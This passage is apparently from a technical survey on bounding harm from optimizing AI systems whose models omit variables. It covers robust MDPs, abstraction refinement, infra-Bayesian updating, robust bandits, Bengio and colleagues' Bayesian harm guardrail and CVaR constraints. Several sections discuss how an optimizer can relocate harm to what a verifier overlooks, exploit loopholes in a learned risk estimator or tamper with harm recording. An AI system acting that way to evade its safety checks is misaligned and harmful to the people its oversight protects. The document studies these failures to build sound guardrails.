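They called the resulting bounds tight. The bounds are tight for the probability of success, which is guaranteed to be at least 99.994% and is actually 99.999%. But the guaranteed maximum probability of failure is 62 in a million, nearly five times the true value of 13 in a million. A regulator with a limit of 50 in a million would have to reject this protocol based on the coarse model, even though it is safe.

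The order of moves matters if the controller can't observe the hidden variable. In the game, player 2 moves after player 1 has picked the sub-state, which suits a system that can see its own full state. Suppose the factory has two control settings. The first carries a risk of 1% with a clean filter and 8% with a clogged one, and the second has these risks reversed. In the game, player 2 can always keep the risk at 1% by picking the setting that suits the filter. A controller that can't see the filter must choose first, and the filter may be in the wrong condition for either setting, so it can only guarantee a risk of at most 8%. It could reduce this to 4.5% by choosing between the settings with equal probability, provided the filter's condition doesn't depend on the draw.

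A verifier for such a system should therefore check a policy that reads only the coarse state. Dean and colleagues' interval method produces this kind of policy because it assigns one action to each block.

### Independent choices at every step

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, allowed more general sets. Each state and action has a set of possible distributions, and an imagined opponent who knows the policy picks the worst. He wrote the method for rewards. For the chance R of harm within n steps, it becomes

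Rₙ(s) = the minimum over actions u of the maximum over p in G(s, u) of Σ p(s′) Rₙ₋₁(s′)

with R equal to 1 in every bad state. This calculation is robust value iteration.

Consider the factory again, without the standby option. The worst chance of a release is 8% within one step and 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, within two. Over ten steps it is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

Here the opponent has chosen a clogged filter ten times. Now suppose that workers replace a clogged filter after one step and that a new filter stays clean for at least ten. The filter can then be clogged only once, and the worst case is

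1 − 0.92 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 16%

Both bounds are sound under the maintenance rule. The first is about three and a half times as high because it ignores the connection between steps. The bound rises with the number of clogged steps that the rules allow:

| Clogged steps possible out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case chance of a release | 10% | 16% | 22% | 37% | 57% |

Iyengar calls the independence behind the 57% figure *rectangularity*. In a rectangular set, the opponent's choice at one state and step does not limit its choices at any other. The name fits because the full set is a product of the sets for single steps, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The rule "clogged at most once" isn't rectangular, because a clog in step 3 rules out one in step 7.

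Rectangularity makes the computation easy because the verifier can find the worst distribution for each state separately, using only the risks already computed for the next step. Iyengar proved that the recursion gives the true worst case for rectangular sets, and argued that justifying the recursion requires some form of rectangularity. For sets based on statistical confidence regions, he found that the robust calculation takes only modestly more work than the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, likewise concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". Their method in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (2005) also covers nonconvex sets, such as the factory's pair of distributions.

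Paschalidis and Kang observe in *A Robust Approach to Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* that policies designed for the worst case tend to be conservative. Iyengar also concedes that an opponent who makes independent choices is not always an appropriate model.

Making the adversary commit in advance doesn't necessarily lower the bound. Wu and Koutsoukos distinguish probabilities that are unknown but fixed from those an adversary picks anew at every step. In the factory, a filter that stays clogged throughout also gives 57%, so lowering the bound requires knowing that it can't stay clogged. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) examines more generally how static formulations of the problem relate to game formulations.

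The 16% figure also depends on the policy. If the control system sets the maintenance schedule and gains from postponing replacements, optimization favors leaving the filter clogged for all ten steps, and 57% is then the correct risk. A limit taken from old maintenance records would fail for the same reason as the 1.6 ratio in the city. The factory can rely on 16% only if something enforces the limit under every available policy, such as an automatic shutdown after one clogged step.

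### Choices that depend on each other

In simple cases a verifier can represent the connection between steps by adding a memory variable. It can split "running" into "no clog so far" and "one clog already". In the first state the opponent may choose the clogged filter, but this moves the factory to the second state, where only the clean filter is available. The choices in the new model are independent again, and robust value iteration gives 16%.

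However, the memory can become very large. If a factory has 30 filters, each of which may clog once, the model has to record which ones have already clogged. There are 4,526 combinations if at most three can clog, and over a billion without that limit.

Another kind of dependence arises when the set consists of several complete models and one of them is true throughout. Suppose a plan runs two factories for one step each, and exactly one has a clogged filter, but nobody knows which. Under either model, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.92 × 0.99, or about 9%. A rectangular set lets the opponent clog both filters, which raises the bound to 15%.

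This looseness is easy to avoid for one fixed policy, because the verifier can check the policy against each model in turn and take the worst result. Finding the best policy is harder, because an action that lowers the risk under one model may raise it under another, so the planner has to choose the actions for all states together. In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, Steimle and colleagues (2021) note that earlier mixed-integer programming methods could handle only small problems of this kind. Their branch-and-bound method, which uses the problem's split into separate models, performed significantly better.

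Hidden models also make memory useful to the controller. Iyengar proved that under rectangularity, the best policy can be based on the current state alone. But if one unknown model holds throughout, a warning sign at the first factory is evidence about the second, so the controller should remember it. With two possible observations per step, a policy may have to distinguish 1,024 histories after ten steps and about a trillion after forty.

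### Splitting blocks when the bound is too loose

A loose bound may mean that the system is dangerous or that the model is too coarse. *Abstraction refinement* distinguishes these cases by splitting blocks and computing the bound again. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) automated this for the game described above. The procedure starts with three blocks: the initial states, the target states and everything else. It computes a lower and an upper bound and stops if they are close enough.

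If they aren't, it compares the sub-states that player 1 picked to reach each bound. In the factory, the clean filter produces the lower bound and the clogged filter produces the upper one, so the procedure splits "running" by filter condition. The new model includes the chances of moving between the two conditions. Kattenbelt and colleagues proved that a finer partition never loosens the bounds, and that some block can always be split while a gap remains. For a finite model, the procedure therefore eventually reaches any desired precision.

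In one of the paper's largest tests, another version of Zeroconf, the method reduced 2,092,513 states to 855, with bounds that differed by less than 0.01%. This took 128 rounds of refinement and 3,300 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the abstractions, because the prototype first constructed the full model and then reduced it each time. PRISM, an existing verification tool, checked the full model in 270 seconds and was also faster in every other case where the paper reports both times.

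Refinement is therefore worthwhile mainly when the full model is too large to build and the abstraction has to come directly from a program or another compact description. Kattenbelt and colleagues report that later work built abstractions this way for network software written in C, which was well beyond the reach of earlier probabilistic tools. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a similar refinement loop in Storm, a general-purpose verification tool.

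Ordinary value iteration can also underestimate the probability of harm, making a system look safer than it is. It starts from zero, approaches the true probability from below and stops when its estimates barely change, which can happen well before they reach the true value. Researchers have found such errors in standard benchmarks and real case studies. A safer version runs a second calculation downward from 1 and stops when the two nearly meet. The prototype of Kattenbelt and colleagues used the ordinary stopping rule, so its upper bounds lack this protection.

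The main limitation for harm relocation is that refinement can only use distinctions in the detailed model. If no model includes the filter, the procedure can't split "running" by filter condition. An engineer can still assign the interval 1–8% by judgment, but the guarantee then depends on that judgment being right.

### Learned models and unfamiliar states

An AI system that learns its world model has no detailed model from which to compute the intervals, so it has to estimate the abstraction error from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* points out that current estimates tend to be conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. Neither assumption is reliable while the system is still changing its policy, because a new policy leads it to new states.

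The paper gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot discovers a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward, and its world model predicts that it is safe. But forklifts use the shortcut, and the robot has never seen them there. Even a tiny average error measured in the main corridor would not show whether the model is accurate about the shortcut.

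As a remedy, the paper proposes error estimates that change as data arrives, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified and limit planning there. It also points to safe policy improvement, a method that keeps a set of world models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one under all of them. This worst-case constraint applies to whole models, so it gives no protection if they all omit the forklifts. Existing versions need a lot of data and work mainly in small environments. Recent theory extends the guarantees to deep learning, but the paper finds no practical algorithm that uses the world model to act. The proposal is a research agenda and includes no experiments.

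## Sets of probability distributions and infra-Bayesian agents

An engineer who assigns a hidden filter the interval 1–8% fixes the uncertainty set before the system runs. A learning agent also has to revise its set as observations arrive, and to act in the meantime. Decision theorists have long studied how to do both with sets of probability distributions. Infra-Bayesianism extends their work to agents that learn about environments too complicated for them to model exactly.

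### Credal sets and upper expectations

The *credal sets* of the 2024 framework each represent an uncertain belief. They are closed and convex, and convex means that if a set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit Isaac Levi with the name and Peter Walley with the general theory. For a credal set C and a quantity f, the *lower and upper expectation* are the smallest and largest expected values that the set allows:

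lower expectation of f = the minimum over P in C of E_P[f]

upper expectation of f = the maximum over P in C of E_P[f]

When the chance of bad wind in the city was between 10% and 40%, the lower and upper expectations of the small district's exposure were 6.5 and 11. A limit on the upper expectation is a *distributionally robust constraint*, because it must hold for every distribution in the set.

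Suppose the city's model records only that mean exposure is 9. The credal set then contains every distribution of exposure among residents that has this mean. If a share q of residents breathes more than 15, they alone add more than 15q to the mean, so q must be below 9/15, or 0.6. But q can be arbitrarily close to 0.6, if just under 60% of residents breathe slightly more than 15 and the rest breathe clean air. The upper probability that a random resident breathes more than 15 is therefore 0.6. The lower probability is 0, because everyone may breathe exactly 9.

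Further facts narrow the interval. The upper probability falls to 0.4 if everyone breathes at least 5, and to 0.1 if the variance of exposure is at most 4. But like the 1.6 ratio, a variance measured under earlier plans may not hold for the plan the optimizer selects, such as Plan B, whose variance is about 182.

Credal sets can also represent ignorance about how two events are connected. Suppose each of two filters has a 10% chance of clogging. The probability that both clog is 1% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 10% if they may share an unrecorded cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general rule that the probability of X and Y together lies between max{0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1} and min{p(X), p(Y)}.

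Convexity makes the opposite belief, that two events are certainly independent, hard to express. In the encyclopedia's example, X and Y are independent, and either both have probability 1/3 or both have probability 2/3. A convex set containing these two distributions must also contain their even average, which gives X and Y together a probability of 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. Including the average doesn't change any upper expectation, since an average never exceeds the larger of two numbers, but the set no longer expresses certainty that X and Y are independent.

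### The maxmin rule

An agent following the *maxmin rule* picks the action with the highest lower expectation. The rule's best-known motivation is an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet wins if the marble is | Possible chance of winning | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
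| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the first bet to the second and the fourth to the third. No single distribution explains both preferences, because the first preference implies that red is more likely than blue and the second preference implies the reverse. The maxmin rule recommends both choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments find this pattern to be rarer than people assume. It also describes how Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the pattern without sets of distributions, by proposing that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet has an advantage over them. That suspicion may be misplaced in a laboratory, but it fits harm relocation well, because the optimizer that produces the plan gains from whatever the verifier overlooks.

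*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives the rule from conditions on preferences over acts, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Three standard conditions are that the agent must rank all acts consistently, small enough changes in a mixture must not reverse a strict preference, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state must rank at least as high.

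The fourth condition, *certainty-independence*, is new. If the agent prefers f to g, it must also prefer a mixture of f and a constant act h to the same mixture of g and h, and vice versa. The classical condition allows h to be any act, which rules out hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, neither a bet on blue nor a bet on yellow guarantees any chance of winning, but a fair coin toss between the two wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Mixing with a constant act can't remove uncertainty in this way. Under the fifth condition, *uncertainty aversion*, an agent that is indifferent between f and g must like a mixture of them at least as much as either.

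Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences meet these five conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C such that the agent ranks each act f by

the minimum over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

If the agent isn't indifferent among all acts, C is unique. The theorem shows that maxmin choices are coherent, but C is whichever set reproduces the agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy every condition with a set that excludes the true distribution. Critics also object that maxmin can paralyze choice when the set is wide.

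Kosoy and Pathak cite Dalrymple for cases where a single distribution isn't enough. In one, a bettor can choose heads, tails, or a 20-sided die landing on 12 or more, which wins 45% of the time. Any single probability for heads gives at least one coin bet a 50% or better chance of winning, so the die always looks worse than that bet. But if someone who can predict the bet has rigged the coin, either coin bet loses. If the set includes every probability of heads, each coin bet's lowest probability of winning is 0, so the maxmin rule picks the die.

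One reply is that conditional probabilities are enough, because a bettor can assign a 0% chance of winning given a bet on heads, 0% given tails and 45% given the die. This works if the bettor knows that the coin depends on the bet. Dalrymple answers that such a list isn't a probability distribution over how the coin lands, so the dispute is partly about terminology. An inspector who can visit only one of two sites has the same problem if the polluter dumps waste at the other. Both approaches must let the unknown depend on the action, as the set Z(a) did.

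### When learning widens the interval

The usual way to update a credal set is to condition each distribution in it on the observation. This can produce odd results.

Suppose the factory's filter is clogged with probability 10%. With the same release risks as before, 8% if clogged and 1% if clean, the overall risk is 1.7%. The factory also has a warning light, but nobody knows whether it lights up for a clogged filter or for a clean one, and the credal set contains every probability for the two wirings. Whether the light is on or off, one wiring implies that the filter is clogged and the other that it is clean, so the risk after looking at the light is anywhere from 1% to 8%. A verifier with a limit of 5% therefore approves the factory before looking at the light and rejects it afterwards.

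This is *dilation*, in which learning a fact widens the interval. In Roger White's example, someone takes a fair coin, writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side and the false one on the other, then paints over the coin so that an observer can't tell which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with X showing. Before the toss, the observer's probability of heads was 1/2. Now it equals the probability of X, about which the observer knows nothing, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

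The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the update by arguing that each distribution in the set is updated sensibly. The light is irrelevant only if the two wirings are equally likely, and the set includes many distributions in which they are not. Still, dilation undermines I. J. Good's result for single distributions, which is roughly that new information has positive expected value. The verifier here would approve more safe plants if it ignored the light.

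Evidence can also fail to narrow a credal set. If the probability that a pipe has a hidden leak could be anything from 0 to 1, that range stays the same after any amount of inconclusive evidence, because the set always contains starting probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence barely changes them. Walley regarded this as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance and noted that evidence can still narrow sets that start close to it. For example, if the interval starts at 1–99% and ten independent readings are each twice as likely with a leak as without one, the lower end rises to about 91%. If the leak doesn't affect the readings, however, no number of readings narrows the interval.

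### The infra-Bayesian update

The plan "run whatever the light shows" has a total risk of 1.7% under every wiring, but the factory verifier still changes its verdict because conditioning discards the branch in which the light showed something else. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2020, keeps that branch in the calculation.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa (their forum names), explains the update with two possible environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent receives 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent can't assign probabilities to the two environments.

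If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The remaining choice is what to say after heads. Before the toss, a plan to say "tails" both times is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees at least 0.5. A plan to match the coin is worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" both times therefore has the highest guaranteed value among plans that don't randomize.

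Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent conditions in the ordinary way. Each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both guarantee 0 and the agent has no reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian update instead multiplies each environment's remaining rewards by the probability of what the agent saw, here 0.5, and adds the value the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That value is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

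| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The guaranteed values are the same as before the toss, and the agent says "tails" as planned.

In general, an infra-Bayesian belief is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a probability distribution multiplied by some factor and b is an offset. The value of a plan with payoff f is the minimum of m(f) + b over the set. After an observation, the agent restricts each m to the outcomes that remain possible, adds to b the value that m gave to the plan on the outcomes now ruled out, and then rescales the results. A set of such pairs that meets certain technical conditions is called an *infradistribution*.

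The update keeps plans consistent because it only moves value between the terms m(f) and b. If two plans agree on the ruled-out branch, the update leaves each plan's m(f) + b unchanged for every pair (m, b), so the minimum and the ranking don't change either. In the factory, the risks in the light-on and light-off branches always add up to 1.7%. A verifier that limits this total can therefore look at the light without changing its verdict.

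Both parts of the pair are necessary. If the observation had a probability of 50% in one environment and 1% in another, scaling alone would leave the second with payoffs of at most 0.01. The minimum would then almost always come from the environment that the evidence counts against. The offset adds back the expected value, in that environment, of the branch that was not observed.

A drawback of the offset is that it depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done in the other branch. An updated infradistribution is therefore valid only for the goal and plan that produced it, whereas an ordinary posterior can be used with any goal. A verifier that changed its safety specification halfway through would have to recompute the offsets.

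Infra-Bayesian agents can combine hypotheses in two ways. A *Knightian mixture* values each action by its worst case across all hypotheses, while a *classical mixture* assigns each hypothesis a probability and averages their worst cases using those weights. Suppose one hypothesis guarantees 0.8 for action A and 0.6 for action B, and another says that anything could happen, which guarantees 0 for both. A Knightian mixture gives both actions a value of 0. A classical mixture with weights of 95% and 5% gives 0.76 and 0.57, so the agent picks A, as it would without the second hypothesis.

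The second hypothesis still affects a safety limit, though. If the first hypothesis allows at most a 1% chance of harm and the second allows up to 100%, the classical mixture gives an upper bound of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. No action can bring this bound below 5%.

### Beliefs more general than sets

A credal set divides distributions into possible and impossible ones. Dalrymple has proposed a generalization in which a belief assigns every distribution a level of inconsistency between zero and infinity. A credal set is the special case in which its members have level zero and all others have level infinity. The agent combines several beliefs by adding the levels they assign to each distribution. Beliefs of this kind can also express independence, because the distributions with a low level don't have to form a convex set.

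Bayesian updating also becomes addition. The agent adds the levels for its prior, its likelihood function and the observation, and recovers the usual posterior plus a constant. That constant is the surprisal of the data, the negative logarithm of their probability under the whole model. An ordinary update discards it by rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Keeping it could help reveal an omitted variable, since data that fit every hypothesis badly suggest that the model lacks something. Any particular long record is improbable, though, so the agent would need to compare the surprisal with the value expected under its model. It would still miss an omitted variable that does not affect the data.

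Supporters of *probabilistic dependency graphs*, which Richardson and Halpern developed, object that this freedom leaves too much work to the modeler. People already complain that specifying one joint distribution over many variables is hard, and assigning a level to every such distribution is far harder. A dependency graph consists of local conditional probabilities, each with a degree of confidence, and these probabilities may conflict. A formula uses the graph to assign each distribution a level of inconsistency. Dalrymple accepts these graphs as the best language so far for writing such beliefs down, and regards the levels as what the language means.

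The graphs' supporters answer that the levels lose useful information. Someone who specifies the probability of a clog and the probability of a release given a clog can end up with the same joint distribution as someone who specifies the probability of a release and the probability of a clog given a release. But if the release sensor turns out to be faulty, only the graphs show which numbers to revise. A verifier needs this information because it must be able to trace a bound to the assumptions behind it.

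### Hypotheses that leave variables open

Standard learning guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. An omitted variable usually breaks this assumption. If exposure depends on wind and no hypothesis includes wind, no hypothesis gives the right distribution of exposure from day to day. The agent may settle on the hypothesis that best fits past data, but that hypothesis can be badly wrong about a new plan.

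Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realizability is unrealistic for any agent in the physical world, because an exact description of that world would need an astronomically large number of states and far more computing resources than the agent has. Diffractor and Vanessa add that the world contains the agent and may contain other, more complex agents. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* likewise motivates infra-Bayesianism with agents that cannot initially consider the true environment possible.

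An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be true without being complete. It might specify that every other bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the remaining bits open. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how it moves and how the objects it handles behave, but its hypotheses allow a set of distributions for what people do, which may depend on how the robot treated them earlier. The learner still needs a hypothesis whose sets contain the environment's behavior, but one is enough, and the learner no longer has to know in advance which set is right.

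Other ways of relaxing realizability also have limits. One adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. That hypothesis typically has to be nearly right everywhere, but realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. Another method draws a ball of fixed shape around a simulation and trains the agent in that simulation, so it needs an accurate simulation.

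### Robust bandits

In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and sees what each choice yields. In a *robust bandit*, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round, the learner picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution from h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome y from that distribution and receives a reward r(x, y). The adversary can change its choice from round to round and react to what the learner has done.

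The guaranteed value V* is the highest lower expectation of reward that any arm has under h*. Regret over T rounds measures how far the learner falls short of it:

regret = T × V* − the expected total reward

Suppose arm A yields between 0.6 and 0.9 on average, and arm B yields between 0.3 and 1. V* is then 0.6, and a learner that always plays A has no regret, even if B yields 1 every time. Appel and Kosoy justify this modest standard by pointing to a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The standard becomes stricter when the environment is favorable and the hypothesis class is rich enough. If the class includes the hypothesis that B yields at least 0.95, and that hypothesis is also true, the learner must come close to 0.95.

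Appel and Kosoy reduce the problem to prediction. Their estimator works like a betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. Each of these bettors profits when the market's predictions fall outside its hypothesis's sets, and another bettor profits when the market predicts too much reward. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays constant whatever the outcome. No bettor can profit forever, so both kinds of error must remain small. With a thousand hypotheses, the total prediction error, measured as a squared distance, stays below about 12 with 99% probability, no matter how many rounds follow.

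The learner then chooses actions that either earn close to the guaranteed value or help tell the remaining hypotheses apart. If the learner can also keep its prediction errors low, a measure of how well the problem allows this trade-off determines whether learning is possible, meaning that regret grows more slowly than T by a factor of some fixed power of T.

For robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the credal sets, Appel and Kosoy obtained regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by Kosoy had the same dependence on T but grew with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis class, and the new one grows only in proportion to it. They also treated learning in Markov decision processes with an opponent like Iyengar's. With S states, A actions, episodes of length H and T episodes, their bound is of order

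H √(S³ A T)

An earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only in the long run. It is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms and putting both bounds on the same reward scale. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy left open whether any fast algorithm achieves their rate.

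### Learners that run in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient learner for a class of robust bandits. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis constrains the average outcome y for arm x by

Cy + Bx + d = 0

where the matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown. In the city, such an equation could tie the mean exposure to the plan and leave the split between the districts open. A further condition keeps the solutions of the equation from merely grazing the edge of the outcome ball.

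The learner maintains an ellipsoid that covers the combinations of arm and average outcome seen so far, without trying to find the whole equation. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It plays the arm with the best score until the running average strays too far, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the learner may never discover it, but loses no reward as a result. If the adversary starts using that freedom later, the average moves and the learner responds. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T.

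The learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is the best possible, apart from those factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, which have a lower bound of order √T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a rate of T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T by working from their notes. Over a million rounds, this reduces the leading term from 10,000 to 1,000.

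Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the constraints involve products of three unknowns instead of two. Hardness for the simplex is a serious limitation because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex. In these cases even planning is hard, so a learner that knew the true hypothesis would still struggle to find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where planning is easy but learning is hard.

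These theorems offer limited protection against harm relocation for two reasons. First, the reward is a known function of the outcome that the learner sees, so harm in the village beyond the city limits affects neither the reward nor the regret unless someone measures it there. Second, regret is summed over all rounds. A total shortfall of 1,000 over a million rounds is small on average, but it could come from a thousand rounds in which everything is lost. That may be acceptable for advertising revenue but not for toxic releases.

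### Bounds from cautious but plausible theories

A verifier that must prevent harm from the outset can't learn by trying dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead use existing data to assess the risk of each proposed action. They start with a countable collection of theories, each predicting the observations and the probability of harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability, and the verifier looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high probability of harm.

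Suppose four theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 7%, which is too low if theory 3 or 4 is true. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues take their bound from the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. Here that is theory 3, so the bound is 50%. They prove that this bound is eventually valid, but do not show how much data that takes.

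A second theorem covers data that aren't independent, such as data from an agent that is changing its behavior. The verifier lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any kept theory predicts. With α at 0.1, the verifier keeps theories 1 and 2, and the bound is 2%. The bound rises to 50% with α at 0.05 and to 90% with α at 0.01.

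The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. This is because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The posterior then stays above α, so the verifier always keeps the true theory. This argument depends only on the posterior, so the bound holds for all times and all proposed actions at once. An optimizer that searches through more actions therefore does not make failure more likely, unlike in the earlier case, where the chance of failure could grow to Nδ.

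But the required α can be tiny. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten arms for up to 25 steps, and the episode ended in an explosion if the reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 theories with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as the simple average. Bengio and colleagues list overestimating harm and the difficulty of computing the posteriors as open problems. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator, because loopholes would undo the protection against search.

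For omitted variables, the main question is whether any theory includes them. Suppose one theory counts smoke in the village as harm and another counts only harm within the city. Both predict the same city records, so those records never change their relative probability. If α is small enough, the verifier keeps both theories and uses the higher estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues make this point about tampering. A theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm agree as long as the recording works, so a verifier that keeps both could reject the first attempt to tamper with the recording. An average over the theories would also include the village theory, but only in proportion to its weight.

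If no theory in the collection includes the village, the bound is no better than the city's original model. The guarantee requires the true theory to be in the collection with a positive prior, which is the realizability assumption that infra-Bayesianism is meant to avoid. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the observations best, and these may badly underestimate a harm that hasn't occurred yet. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data.

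Burgess and Cohen, in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, pursue this with models that can abstain. A weather model makes predictions only when the next observation concerns the weather, and a politics model only when it concerns politics, so no single model has to cover everything. If the collection includes an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate at the steps where that model is active, and a similar harm bound holds at those steps with probability 1 − δ. There is no bound at steps where no accurate model is active. Unlike an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, which can be vague about part of an outcome, a partial model either makes a prediction or abstains. Burgess and Cohen have not yet proved that their bound approaches the true probability of harm, which would limit how conservative the bound is.

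## Constraints that protect subpopulations and hidden causes the model does not record

A verifier that compares theories can protect the village outside the city only if at least one of those theories includes the village. People already in the model are easier to protect. If the harm to each of them is known, one constraint can cover every group above a chosen size, including groups nobody has thought to list.

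### The worst-off tenth

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average harm among the worst-off share α of a population. Under Plan B in the two-district city, a tenth of residents breathe 50 and the rest breathe 5, so CVaR at 10% is 50. At 20%, half of the worst-off group lives in the large district, so CVaR is 27.5. At 100%, CVaR is the population mean, 9.5. Under Plan A, CVaR is 9 at every level.

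A group that makes up at least a share α of the population can't have a higher average than the worst-off α, whatever its members have in common. A cap on CVaR is therefore a worst-case constraint over all such groups. If the city caps the 10% CVaR at 15, Plan A passes and Plan B fails, even though districts don't appear in the constraint.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, build on a formula that makes this limit easy to compute. Let X be the harm to a random member of the population P, and let (X − η)₊ be the amount by which X exceeds a cutoff η, or zero if it doesn't. Then

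the highest E_Q[X] over groups Q of share at least α = the minimum over η of η + E_P[(X − η)₊] / α

This holds because a group of share α gives each person at most 1/α times their weight in the whole population. For any cutoff η, the group's average harm is at most η plus its average excess above η, and that excess is at most 1/α times the population's average excess. The right side is therefore never below the worst-off group's average harm, and it equals that average when η is the level of harm at which the worst-off share begins. We can therefore search over the single number η instead of every possible group. For Plan B at 20%, that level is 5, and the formula gives 5 + 0.1 × 45 / 0.2 = 27.5.

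Groups smaller than α get weaker protection. If only 2% of residents lived in the small district, CVaR at 10% would be 14 despite the district's exposure of 50, and the plan would pass. A group can also shrink because of the harm itself. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models an online service whose users leave more often the worse it works for them. In one example, two equally large groups want estimates of −1 and 1, and the service chooses the estimate with the lowest average squared error. An estimate of 0 treats the groups alike, but any small difference in their sizes pulls the estimate toward the larger group. More of the smaller group then leave, and the service ends up fitting only one group. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if each group's loss stays low enough in every round, and enough new users of each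 kind keep arriving, no group's share falls below the chosen minimum.

### What a mean can guarantee, and what measurement adds

To compute CVaR, the verifier needs the distribution of exposure across residents. The original city model records only the mean m, so the verifier has to allow for the possibility that a fraction α of residents breathes all the pollution, which would make their average exposure m/α. Under Plan A, that average is 90 when the group is a tenth of the residents.

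To guarantee at most 15 for every tenth, the city would have to keep the mean at or below 1.5. Plan A's pollution would have to fall by five sixths. If output fell in proportion, it would drop from 100 to about 17.

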